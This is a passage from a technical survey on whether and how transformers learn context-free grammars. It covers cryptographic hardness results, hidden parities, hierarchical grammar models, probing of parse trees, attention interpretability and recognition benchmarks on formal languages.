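Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended the result in 1991 to learners that can also choose strings and ask whether they are valid. Angluin had shown earlier that such questions make finite-state devices learnable in polynomial time. Under the same cryptographic assumptions, they are not enough to make context-free grammars in general learnable in polynomial time.

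The argument applies to any learner that runs in polynomial time, including gradient descent on a transformer of any design. But it shows only that some grammars are hard to learn from specially chosen strings, not that a typical grammar is hard to learn.

### Does the RSA assumption still hold?

The proofs assume that no polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer can invert RSA or factor large numbers. As of 5 December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an algorithm. In September an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explained that ordinary computers still could not factor a 2,048-bit number. On 30 November, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported many rumours about imminent dangers to current encryption but no specific information.

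But the assumption has become less certain. In early December the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the affected systems included anything based on RSA. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributed the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought it wrong to say that anyone had "cracked" encryption.

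A new algorithm could make today's keys unsafe without contradicting the assumption. It could factor 2,048-bit numbers in a day and still take more than polynomial time as the numbers grow. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that quantum computers can factor in polynomial time, so the assumption already fails for them. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't settle whether the assumption holds for ordinary computers. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) points out that the security of public-key encryption is a separate question.

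If factoring were easy, a similar argument could use lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shallow circuits can compute pseudorandom functions based on these problems, so small grammars can hide their keys too. Anthropic published new attacks on lattice problems on 30 November, but the main one needs a quantum computer and a lattice with special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream systems that lack this structure. The conclusion that some grammars are hard to learn is therefore probably more secure than RSA.

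### A parity that averages don't reveal

Some grammars defeat gradient descent without any cryptography. Consider strings of n random bits followed by one more bit, which is the parity of the bits in certain secret positions. For n = 3 and secret positions 1 and 3, the following grammar generates them:

- `S → 0E₁`, `S → 1O₁`
- `E₁ → 0E₂`, `E₁ → 1E₂`, `O₁ → 0O₂`, `O₁ → 1O₂`
- `E₂ → 0E₃`, `E₂ → 1O₃`, `O₂ → 0O₃`, `O₂ → 1E₃`
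- `E₃ → 0`, `O₃ → 1`

E means that the number of ones in secret positions so far is even, and O means that it is odd. Position 2 isn't secret, so its rules never switch between E and O. The string `1010` has the derivation `S ⇒ 1O₁ ⇒ 10O₂ ⇒ 101E₃ ⇒ 1010`. For n bits, 4n rules are enough. If the two rules for each bit are equally likely, the first n bits are completely random and only the last one is predictable.

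A learner might try to find the secret positions one at a time, by checking which bits tend to agree with the last one. The table shows why this fails:

| First three bits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit (secret positions 1 and 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess: position 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess: positions 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

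Both guesses are right for exactly four of the eight strings, although each includes one of the secret positions. For every n, any wrong guess gives the right answer for exactly half of the strings. This is because a guess gives the right answer when the positions that are in only one of the two sets, guessed or secret, contain an even number of ones, and half of all strings meet that condition. A guess that misses one of fifty secret positions therefore does no better than one that misses all of them, so a learner can't find the answer by gradually improving its guess.

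A statistical query learner sees only averages. It can choose any function that gives each string a score between −1 and 1 and ask for the average score, but the answer may be off by up to τ. Such a query measures how strongly the last bit correlates with some function of the others. For any one function, the squared correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation above τ. For the rest, "no correlation" is an acceptable answer. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query can therefore eliminate at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. Kearns introduced this kind of learner in the 1990s and proved that it can't learn parities efficiently.

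Gradient descent resembles such a learner, because it adjusts the weights using averages over a batch of examples, and random sampling and rounding make those averages inexact. The resemblance isn't perfect, because Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples, with enough precision, can imitate any polynomial-time learner if the network is specially designed for it. There is no sign that ordinary training does this.

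Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, learns the parity easily. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is secret and 0 otherwise. Each string gives one equation, in which 1 + 1 counts as 0:

- `1010` gives c₁ + c₃ = 0.
- `0111` gives c₂ + c₃ = 1.
- `1110` gives c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

The first and third equations show that c₂ = 0. The second then gives c₃ = 1, and the first gives c₁ = 1. For n = 100, 110 random strings determine all the secret positions with probability above 99.9%, and solving the equations takes about a million elementary steps. The examples therefore contain enough information to find the secret positions, but averages over the examples don't reveal them.

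Chiang and Cholak's transformer can compute this parity if an extra layer first blanks out the positions outside the secret set, so expressivity isn't the problem either. Learning would be much easier if the strings recorded the running parity after each bit as an intermediate step, because each recorded parity would depend only on the previous one and at most one new bit.

Elimination works only if the examples contain no errors. Suppose the grammar has two more rules, `E₃ → 1` and `O₃ → 0`, each with a probability of 10%. Some equations are then wrong, and combining equations spreads the errors. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this noisy version.

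### Tasks that need many tokens at once

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a more general measure of this difficulty, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of tokens that together give a noticeable amount of information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. They include these counts because attention can easily average over all positions. A hidden parity over half of the n positions has a globality degree of about n/2. They argue that a transformer trained from scratch can't efficiently learn to do better than guessing if the globality degree keeps growing with the input. Their experiments support this, but the proof needs additional assumptions.

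Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists 2n links between 2n points, in random order, and names two of the points. The links form either one ring, with the named points on opposite sides, or two separate rings of n points, with one named point in each. The transformer has to decide whether the named points are connected. A simple program can decide this in at most n steps by following the links from one of them.

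A learner that sees fewer than n links gets no information about the answer. Numbering the next n links from each of the two points, in the same direction around the rings, gives n pairs of links with matching numbers. Cutting both links of a pair and reconnecting the ends crosswise turns two rings into one, or one ring into two. With fewer than n links, the learner must miss at least one pair completely, so everything it sees fits both answers equally well. The counts don't help, because every point has two links.

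With n = 10, for example, any nine of the twenty links are useless. Ten can help only if they include exactly one link from each pair. For any ten fixed places in the list, this happens in about one input in 180. With n = 20, the corresponding figure is one in 131,000. The number of examples a learner needs to detect these rare cases therefore grows exponentially with n.

The regular language of the five cups behaves similarly to the cycle task, which isn't itself a grammar task. If even one instruction is unknown and equally likely to be any rearrangement, every final arrangement of the cups is equally likely, so the other instructions alone give no information about whether the cups return to their places.

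Abbe and colleagues found that a chain of thought doesn't remove the barrier if the training data lacks useful intermediate steps. If the data includes them, each step can depend on only a few tokens, but the transformer may still fail on inputs that differ from the training data. They therefore proposed an inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each step from only the question and the previous step.

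### Random rules leave correlations

Many grammars are much easier to learn. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) studies a family of grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. The start symbol is one of n_c classes, and L levels of rules lead from it to the tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules, which replace it with s symbols from the level below. The rules are chosen at random, except that no two share a right-hand side, so every string has only one parse tree. All strings have s^L tokens. The network takes a string as input and predicts the class that produced it.

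In experiments, deep networks needed a number of training examples proportional to `n_c · m^L`. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens layer by layer, needed about this many, according to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024). This number is polynomial in the string length, s^L, whereas networks with few layers needed a number that grew exponentially.

Suppose a grammar has ten classes, four levels with 16 symbols each, and eight rules per symbol, where each rule replaces one symbol with two. Its strings have 16 tokens, and the law predicts that about 10 × 8⁴ ≈ 41,000 examples are enough. The grammar generates about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ strings. A fifth level doubles the string length and raises the number of strings to about 10²⁹, but the predicted number of examples rises only to about 330,000.

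The explanation is that a pair of neighbouring tokens gives a clue about the class. The lowest level has 16 × 8 = 128 possible pairs, which makes 1,280 combinations of a pair with a class. In 41,000 strings, each combination appears about 32 times at any given position, and chance typically shifts such a count by about 1/√32, or 18%. But because the rules are random, some pairs are also truly more common in some classes than in others, typically by a relative difference of √(v/m^(L−1)), which for these numbers is √(16/512), or again 18%. With much less data, chance variation would hide this difference.

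Pairs that come from the same symbol are correlated with the classes in the same way. A network can therefore group these pairs as interchangeable and represent each one with the same symbol. This halves the string's length, and the network can repeat the process at the next level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn these grammars layer by layer from only strings and their classes.

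Transformers don't have this built-in preference for neighbouring tokens. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) finds that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers at next-token prediction with more data. The exact law for convolutional networks therefore doesn't apply to transformers, although they can use the same correlations.

The model is also simpler than most grammars of practical interest, because it has no recursion and only one tree shape. Its rules are equally likely, whereas in real languages some constructions are far more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies grammars in which some rules are more likely than others. In its classification tasks, the error declines gradually as the network learns rarer and rarer rules.

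Random rules almost always leave correlations, but a few special choices leave none. Suppose each level has only the symbols 0 and 1, each with two rules. There are six ways to divide the four pairs `00`, `01`, `10` and `11` between them. In four of them, a symbol determines the first or the second symbol of its pair. For example, 0 may become `00` or `01`, and 1 may become `10` or `11`. The first token of the string then always equals the class, so the grammar is trivial to learn.

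In the other two ways, one symbol becomes `00` or `11` and the other becomes `01` or `10`. If 0 gets the equal pairs, the class is the parity of the whole string. Once there are at least two levels, every pair of neighbouring tokens is equally common in both classes. The grammar has as many rules and levels as the easy ones, but a network that looks for correlated pairs won't find any. A learner that tried counting the ones could still solve it. If more complicated rules made the class the parity of the tokens at secret positions, counting all the ones would no longer work.

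For learners that rely on averages, a grammar's difficulty therefore depends on whether small parts of a string correlate with the hidden symbols above them. These correlations have to exist at every level of the tree, or the learner can't infer the levels above. Balanced brackets have them at every level. In a valid string of Dyck-2, the token right after an opening round bracket is often a closing round bracket but never a closing curly one. Once a learner skips over these matched pairs, the brackets around them become neighbours in turn.

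## How well do transformers learn to generate from a grammar?

Transformers can learn intricate grammars from next-token prediction alone when small parts of a string carry clues about the symbols above them in the parse tree. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with grammars they designed to be hard to parse. Their best models usually wrote valid strings of several hundred tokens, and a simple formula could recover most of the parse tree from the models' internal vectors. It is less clear whether the models use anything like a parsing algorithm, and the grammars don't test recursion.

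### Writing valid strings

In the main grammars, the start symbol is at level 1 and the tokens are at level 7. Every level below the start has only three symbols. In the hardest grammar, each symbol has three or four rules, and half of the strings are longer than 247 tokens. With so few symbols, a short stretch of tokens usually fits several phrases, so determining the tree requires a longer context. English is easier to parse from short stretches. In the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase.

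Allen-Zhu and Li used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. Their version has about 86 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated strings, and a fixed training set of 100 million tokens led to similar conclusions. They ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell how much the results depend on the random starting weights.

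To measure accuracy, they had the model generate a string from scratch or continue the first 50 tokens of a valid one, then checked with a conventional parser whether the whole string was valid. A single wrong token can make a string invalid. If 99% of 250-token strings are valid, the model makes such a mistake only about once in 25,000 tokens.

Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models weren't repeating a small set of memorised strings. If a model could write only 40 million different sequences, all equally likely, a sample of 20,000 would contain about five repeated pairs on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. They looked for repeats in the sequences of symbols at intermediate levels of the tree, because a model could vary the tokens while reusing a few larger structures. For the hardest grammar, they estimated that the model could expand the start symbol into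 at least 400 million different sequences at level 5, several times its number of parameters.

A far smaller network was enough to learn a grammar taken from real English. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted 156 common rules from the Penn Treebank, with parts of speech as the tokens. A transformer with 135,000 parameters generated valid strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Networks of these sizes couldn't learn the hardest synthetic grammar.

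The results also depended on how the model represents positions. The original GPT-2 gives each position its own vector, and the model didn't learn the two hardest grammars well with this encoding. It did better when attention scores depended on the distance between tokens, either through a learned term for each distance or through rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors by an angle proportional to their position. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the three tokens of a grammar with 90 words, some of which could stand for more than one token. When the words were equally likely, the model produced valid strings 73% of the time with the original encoding, compared with 98% for learned distances and 96% for rotary encoding. For strings of about 300 tokens, that is roughly one invalidating error per 1,000 tokens with the original encoding and one per 14,000 with learned distances.

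Attention doesn't have to depend on the tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li built a version in which each head always averages the vectors at a fixed number of positions, with one for the first head, three for the second, seven for the third, and so on up to 255. It outperformed the standard GPT on the main grammars, but not the versions with distance-based encodings. The earlier construction for grammars without recursion also fixes its attention weights in advance, which makes this simplification seem more realistic. But Allen-Zhu and Li expect such a model to do much worse on ordinary text.

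Models trained only on valid strings handled errors badly. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15% of the tokens in a prefix with random ones and asked the models for a continuation that fit the original prefix. The models succeeded only about 30% of the time. When some training strings contained errors, success rose to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error, even when only a tenth of the strings did. Training on errors helped only when the models strongly favoured their most probable tokens. With ordinary sampling, they continued correct prefixes correctly but made more mistakes after corrupted ones.

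### The parse tree in the hidden states

To find out what the models had learned about the tree, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in the last layer's vectors by learned weights and adds them up. For each token, the probe predicts the symbol above it at every level of the tree. It can weight positions differently, but not according to which tokens they hold, so it can do little parsing of its own. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest grammar, in per cent:

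| Model | Level 6 (2–3 tokens) | Level 5 (4–9) | Level 4 (8–27) | Level 3 (16–81) | Level 2 (32–243) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, original positions | 100 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 86 |
| GPT, rotary positions | 100 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| GPT, fixed averages | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| DeBERTa (masked) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 78 |
| Untrained GPT | 71 | 50 | 45 | 59 | 69 |

DeBERTa learns by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. It did very well on small phrases but worse than all the other trained models on the largest ones. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually predict a hidden token from about 20 of the nearest tokens, so training does little to make it work out the rest of the tree.

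A similar probe predicted where phrases end with at least 98% accuracy at every level for the standard GPT. This means little for the largest phrases, because so few tokens end one that the probe scores 99.4% even on an untrained network. At level 5, though, training the network raised the accuracy from 86% to 98%. A probe can also identify a phrase's symbol almost perfectly from the vector at the phrase's last token, sometimes together with the neighbouring vectors.

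This resembles CYK, which uses dynamic programming to build answers to large problems from stored answers to smaller ones. Suppose B covers tokens 1 to 5, C covers tokens 6 to 12, and the grammar has the rule `A → BC`. The transformer stores information about B at token 5 and about C at token 12. To identify A at token 12, it needs to bring the information about B there from token 5, much as CYK combines the entries for B and C.

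The attention patterns fit this account. Attention depends mostly on the distance between tokens. After subtracting the average weight for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the last token of a phrase attended unusually strongly to the last tokens of adjacent phrases. A generator also has to work out which symbols can come next. If C must follow B, and B has just ended at token 5, the model needs to look up what could follow the text before B. This requires the same kind of connection between phrase ends.

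The evidence is limited because the probes look only for phrases in the correct tree, whereas CYK also stores phrases that turn out not to belong to it. The version with fixed averages raises a more serious problem. Its attention weights are the same for every string, so they can't pick out phrase ends, yet its vectors encode the tree as well as the rotary version's do. A transformer can therefore compute much the same information without the attention pattern that looks like dynamic programming.

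### Predicting masked words

Masked models have a closer theoretical link to parsing. The best way to predict a hidden word in text from a PCFG is the inside-outside algorithm, as *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* proved in 2023. For each symbol and each span of words, the algorithm computes two quantities:

- The inside probability is the probability that the symbol produces exactly those words.
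- The outside probability is the probability of producing all the other words in the sentence, with the symbol filling the gap.

Suppose a hidden word can be either a noun, with an outside probability of 0.003, or a verb, with an outside probability of 0.001. If a noun is "fish" with probability 0.1 and a verb is "fish" with probability 0.2, the hidden word is "fish" with probability (0.003 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.2) / 0.004, or 12.5%.

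A transformer can run the whole algorithm, but the construction is huge for English. For a grammar with 1,600 non-terminals and a 25-word sentence, it needs about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each and 80,000 numbers per token. BERT, the best-known masked model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 numbers per token. An approximate version keeps only the most frequent symbols and compresses their probabilities. It still needs about 50 layers, but only 15 heads in each and about 1,300 numbers per token. Its parses score 71 out of 100, compared with 79 for the exact algorithm, on a measure that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found.

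To find out whether training leads to something similar, the same study trained masked models on text generated from an English PCFG. This text has no meaning beyond its grammar, so a probe can't use the meanings of words to guess the syntax, as earlier probes of BERT might have. A linear probe of the 12-layer model recovered trees with a score of 71, compared with 82 for the exact algorithm. The score was below 41 when the probe used the input vectors, before any attention.

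A second probe, a small neural network, predicted how likely each span of words was to form a phrase. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the algorithm's probabilities for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. A linear probe's correlation was only 0.51 for ten-word spans, so the neural probe may have computed part of the answer itself. A control experiment trained a probe to predict a random label assigned to each word. On real English sentences, the linear probe was 80% accurate at predicting tree structure from a late layer but only 60% accurate on the random labels. From the input vectors, it was 61% accurate on tree structure and 76% accurate on the random labels. The late layers therefore contain information about the tree that the words alone don't provide.

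So the models seem to compute something close to the algorithm's results. The proof doesn't show that they must use the algorithm, because any method that gives the same predictions has the same loss.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

Attention patterns can be a poor guide to how a model works, even for brackets, where the task is fully understood. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, containing two types of brackets nested at most four deep. When the next token should be a closing bracket, every model chose the right type at least 97% of the time.

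In Yao and colleagues' construction, the second layer attends to the innermost open bracket. Most of the trained models didn't do this, and their patterns varied with the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues compared 40 models on the same prefix by adding up the squared differences in their attention weights. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns.

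So much variety is possible because the model only needs the contributions of matched brackets to cancel. Suppose the first layer computes the depth of each bracket and the second gives every position equal weight. In `{()(`, the brackets could make the following contributions:

1. `{` adds a vector for "curly at depth 1".
2. `(` adds a vector for "round at depth 2".
3. `)` subtracts the same vector, because it closes that bracket.
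4. `(` adds it again.

The total contains "curly at depth 1" and "round at depth 2", so the next closing bracket must be round. Any number of matched pairs can come earlier without changing the total. The average shrinks as the string gets longer, but layer normalisation can restore its size if the normalisation omits the small constant that practical implementations add. Wen and colleagues proved that this works at every length for a fixed maximum depth. They also trained models whose attention weights were always equal, and these were more than 99% accurate.

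For the transformers in this theorem, the cancellation is necessary as well as sufficient. If a matched pair didn't cancel exactly, enough copies of it would outweigh the bracket that is still open. The ordinary trained models didn't cancel matched pairs precisely, and their accuracy fell on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Wen and colleagues then penalised models during training if adding a balanced string before the input changed the output. This made the cancellation more precise and improved accuracy on long strings.

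Inspecting weights one matrix at a time is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can have an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions. Their results weaken any argument that relies on attention patterns alone, including the part of Allen-Zhu and Li's case based on attention between phrase ends. The results don't refute the probing studies, which examined the vectors as well as attention.

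### Why finite grammars don't contradict the limits

Allen-Zhu and Li's results are compatible with the argument that fixed-depth transformers can't recognise some context-free languages, because the grammars in their experiments have no recursion. Every derivation ends after six rounds of rules, so each language is finite, and a large enough transformer of fixed depth could memorise it. The limits concern a single transformer that has to work for strings of every length.

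The same distinction applies to true formulas, which a fixed-depth transformer probably can't recognise in general. If the formulas are never nested more than six levels deep, a fixed number of layers can evaluate them level by level, however long they are. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had 12 layers, twice the number of rounds of rules. Their result is about learning, because gradient descent found weights that handle far more strings than the network could memorise.

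Longer strings from similar grammars wouldn't necessarily reveal the limit either. If every rule replaces one symbol with two, 12 rounds of replacement produce 4,096 tokens, so a model with a few dozen layers could process several thousand tokens level by level. Recursive rules can produce much deeper trees. For example, fifty nested bracket pairs have only 100 tokens, but the outermost pair is 49 levels above the innermost.

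### How the loss divides among parts of a grammar

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) studied how small transformers learn grammars that do have recursion. They divided each grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of a non-terminal and everything it can produce. In a grammar for Python code, for example, expressions form a subgrammar.

The main theorem is that a model's extra loss is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars. Extra loss, technically called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much the model's loss exceeds that of a model that predicts with the exact probabilities. Suppose a model has an extra loss of 0.2 bits on expressions and 0.1 bits on brackets. If every string contains one of each, the total is 0.3 bits. If 30% of strings are expressions and 70% are brackets, the total is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13 bits.

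This weighting is exact only if the model predicts each part equally well wherever it appears. When the parts are alternatives, the model can also assign them the wrong probabilities, which adds to the loss. The general formula seems to leave this out, since it would give even a perfect model some extra loss. But in most of the grammars Schulz and colleagues list, a special token marks the start of each part, so the formula can count this error as loss on that token.

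Recursion multiplies small errors. One of their examples has two rules:

- `S → x`, with probability p
- `S → (S and S)`, with probability 1 − p

Suppose p is 0.6, but a model always gives the two rules equal probability and makes no other errors. Each choice then adds 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 bits, to its expected loss. Let C be this extra loss per choice and K the expected extra loss for the whole string. The first S adds C and produces 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new copies of S on average, each adding K. So K = C + 0.8K, which gives K = 5C, or about 0.15 bits. In general, K = C/(2p − 1). At p = 0.51, the average string contains 50 choices instead of five, so the same extra loss per choice would make K ten times as large.

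### Learning the parts together

Schulz and colleagues tracked these contributions during training, using transformers with at most four layers and 32 numbers per token. The loss on all the parts fell at the same time, whereas children learning a language master simple parts before complicated ones.

The theorem doesn't explain this, because the total would also fall if the model learned the parts one at a time. Schulz and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the parts in parallel, but only for cases where an update that improves one part never makes another worse. They think their models meet this condition but haven't tested it.

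Other experiments did find stages. In 2024 Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart trained transformers to predict only the last token of strings from grammars without recursion, similar to the Random Hierarchy Model. With more training data, the models improved in stages as they learned to use tokens farther back. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes also detected the smallest phrases before the largest. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, the probe's accuracy was already 99.5% for the smallest phrases, but for the two highest levels it was no better than on an untrained network.

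These findings may be compatible. In Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, a model has to group tokens into small phrases before it can find the larger ones. Many of the parts that Schulz and colleagues compared sit side by side in the string, with special tokens marking where each begins and ends, so a model can learn them independently. Parallel learning may therefore be less common in grammars whose phrases have no marked boundaries.

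Schulz and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train on one subgrammar before the whole grammar. They compared 30 models trained this way with 30 trained only on the whole grammar, using the same total number of passes through the data. Two-layer models often reached a lower final loss with the preliminary training, even though they spent less time on the whole grammar, but four-layer models didn't benefit. The models also retained the subgrammar during later training, whether it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the strings.

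Preliminary training also made the attention layers of independently trained models more alike. On a simplified Python grammar, their similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means two models arrange the same tokens identically, apart from rotation and scaling. The similarity of the per-position networks fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. The models still differed greatly, and greater similarity doesn't by itself make a model more accurate.

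### Deeper than the training data

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can handle deep nesting. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on a grammar whose strings are series of bracket groups, each with an `a` at its centre, such as `(a)((a))`. After an opening bracket, the next token is another opening bracket with probability 0.8 and `a` with probability 0.2. The model's predictions stayed accurate when the researchers extended the context with more groups like `(a)`, but got steadily worse as they added more opening brackets instead.

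After a row of opening brackets, the last token alone determines the correct prediction, whatever the depth. A transformer with suitable weights can therefore predict correctly without using a stack or even counting the brackets. Schulz and colleagues likewise suspect that good weights exist but gradient descent fails to find them. The training data does little to push the model towards such weights, because only about one group in 56,000 is at least 50 levels deep, and a depth of 200 practically never occurs. Complete groups at the start of the context made little difference, and even an ungrammatical beginning had almost no effect.

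Schulz and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave long arithmetic expressions to GPT-5.1 Instant, a 2025 OpenAI model. It correctly evaluated all five long but shallow expressions, but only two of the five nested seven levels deep. This could be chance, since all three errors would fall on the deep expressions about one time in twelve if both kinds were equally hard. The Thinking version of the same model, which works through intermediate steps and may also have used a calculator, solved all of them.

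## Where do trained transformers fail to recognise context-free languages?

Small transformers often learn a context-free language almost perfectly at the lengths they see in training but fail on longer strings. Butoi and colleagues measured this on 18 languages: seven regular, four context-free but not regular, and seven not context-free. Of the four that are context-free but not regular, their transformers generalised well only on Majority, the bit strings with more ones than zeros. Scores also depend on the position encodings, the task and the choice of invalid strings, so the low scores on the other three don't show that a transformer can't recognise them.

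### Testing recognition directly

Most earlier experimenters avoided training networks to classify strings as valid or invalid, partly because they would have needed invalid examples. Random strings are a poor choice because they can be too easy to reject. For example, in the language of strings like `001#100`, a marker separates a bit string from its reversal. A valid string has exactly one marker, but a random string of 100 symbols has about 33, so a network can reject it without comparing the two halves.

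Butoi and colleagues therefore mix three kinds of string:

- Half of the strings are valid, with all possible lengths equally likely.
- About a quarter are random.
- About a quarter are valid strings with a few random insertions, deletions and replacements. Small numbers of edits are the most common.

A membership test discards any random or edited string that happens to be valid. The method requires only a way to sample valid strings and test membership, so it works for many non-regular languages.

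The training set for each language has 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test set has 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols. The transformers have five layers, causal masking, sine and cosine position encodings and a special start token. Butoi and colleagues compared them with LSTMs and with simple RNNs, an older kind of network that carries a single vector from one token to the next.

Butoi and colleagues ran two versions of each experiment, which differ in the validation strings used to decide when to stop training and which weights to keep. In the first version, these strings have at most 40 symbols, so nothing favours a solution that also works on longer strings. The average score over ten runs therefore shows what a network tends to learn by default. In the second version, the strings have up to 80 symbols, and the best score in 40 runs shows what training can achieve under favourable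 conditions. They call this best score "expressivity", although it still depends on whether training finds good weights.

The 40 runs cover four training objectives: recognition alone, and recognition combined with next-symbol prediction, language modelling or both. The extra objectives give the network feedback at every token instead of one bit per string, but neither helped consistently, and recognition alone was most often the best choice.

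### Scores on the context-free languages

The four context-free languages are:

- **Majority**, such as `101101`.
- **Stack Manipulation**, which lists a stack from bottom to top, then some operations, then the resulting stack from top to bottom. In `011 POP =10`, removing the top symbol from 011 leaves 01, which reads 10 from the top.
- **Marked Reversal**, such as `001#100`.
- **Unmarked Reversal**, such as `001100`. These are mirror strings of even length.

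The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the average in the first version of the experiment followed by the best score in the second. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
| Stack Manipulation | 66 / 87 | 84 / 93 | 75 / 91 |
| Marked Reversal | 64 / 87 | 70 / 95 | 74 / 95 |
| Unmarked Reversal | 58 / 63 | 72 / 81 | 76 / 88 |

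On Majority, the transformer had the highest average, and its best run reached 99.6%. On the other three languages it came last on both measures. The LSTM's 91% on Stack Manipulation understates what it can learn, because one LSTM in the first version of the experiment reached 98.7%.

The transformer was perfect on only two of the 18 languages, the strings that start with a one and the strings whose first and last symbols match. Both are regular. The simple RNN and the LSTM were perfect or nearly perfect on most of the regular languages. Larger transformers did little better. When Butoi and colleagues doubled the parameter count to 128,000 and trained on recognition alone, the best score rose from 76% to 79% on Marked Reversal and stayed at 63% on Unmarked Reversal.

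### Scoring well without comparing the halves

Some of these scores closely match those of simple checks that never compare the two halves of a string in full. The sampling method makes it possible to estimate what such checks would score on long strings, assuming that half of the edited strings have one edit, a quarter have two, and so on:

| Language | The check accepts strings with | Score of the check | Comparable networks |
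|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Reversal | exactly one marker | 86% | best transformer, 87% |
| Marked Reversal | one marker and an odd length | 95% | best simple RNN and LSTM, 95% |
| Unmarked Reversal | matching first and last symbols | 63% | best transformer, 63% |
| Unmarked Reversal | an even length | 77% | many RNNs and LSTMs, 76% |
| Unmarked Reversal | an even length and several matching pairs at the ends | up to 89% | best LSTM, 88% |

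For example, the check for one marker and an odd length accepts every valid string and rejects almost every random one. About one in five edited strings also pass, because their edits add no marker and leave the length odd. A quarter of the test strings are edited, so the check is wrong about 5% of the time.

Matching scores don't prove that the networks use these checks. But Butoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors on another language, which consists of binary sums written with the lowest digit first, such as `110+01=10100`. The recurrent networks' only mistakes were to accept strings with the right format but the wrong total.

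The transformers did better on short strings. One scored 99% on new Marked Reversal strings of up to 40 symbols, which is more than a check of the format could achieve. It scored 54% on the full test set, about the same as a network that was right up to 40 symbols and guessed on anything longer. The transformer with the best score on the full test set, 87%, scored only 95% on the short strings. Training therefore seems to have produced either a precise rule that worked only at familiar lengths or a rougher one that also worked on longer strings.

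### Counting without position encodings

Earlier experiments had found that transformers can generalise to longer strings if the task only requires counting. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers on 27 languages. The networks had at most four layers and represented each token with at most 32 numbers. At each position they predicted the set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every predicted set was right.

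On Dyck-1, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 brackets were 100% accurate on strings of up to 150. They also learned to tell whether a Boolean expression in prefix notation, with each operator before its operands, was complete. This requires counting the operands still missing. In `and not 0 1`, the count starts at 1, rises to 2 after `and`, stays at 2 after `not`, falls to 1 after `0`, and reaches 0 after `1`.

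The trained networks appeared to compute such counts in the way theory suggests. On the expressions, attention gave all positions nearly equal weight, and its output correlated at 0.99 with the count divided by the length.

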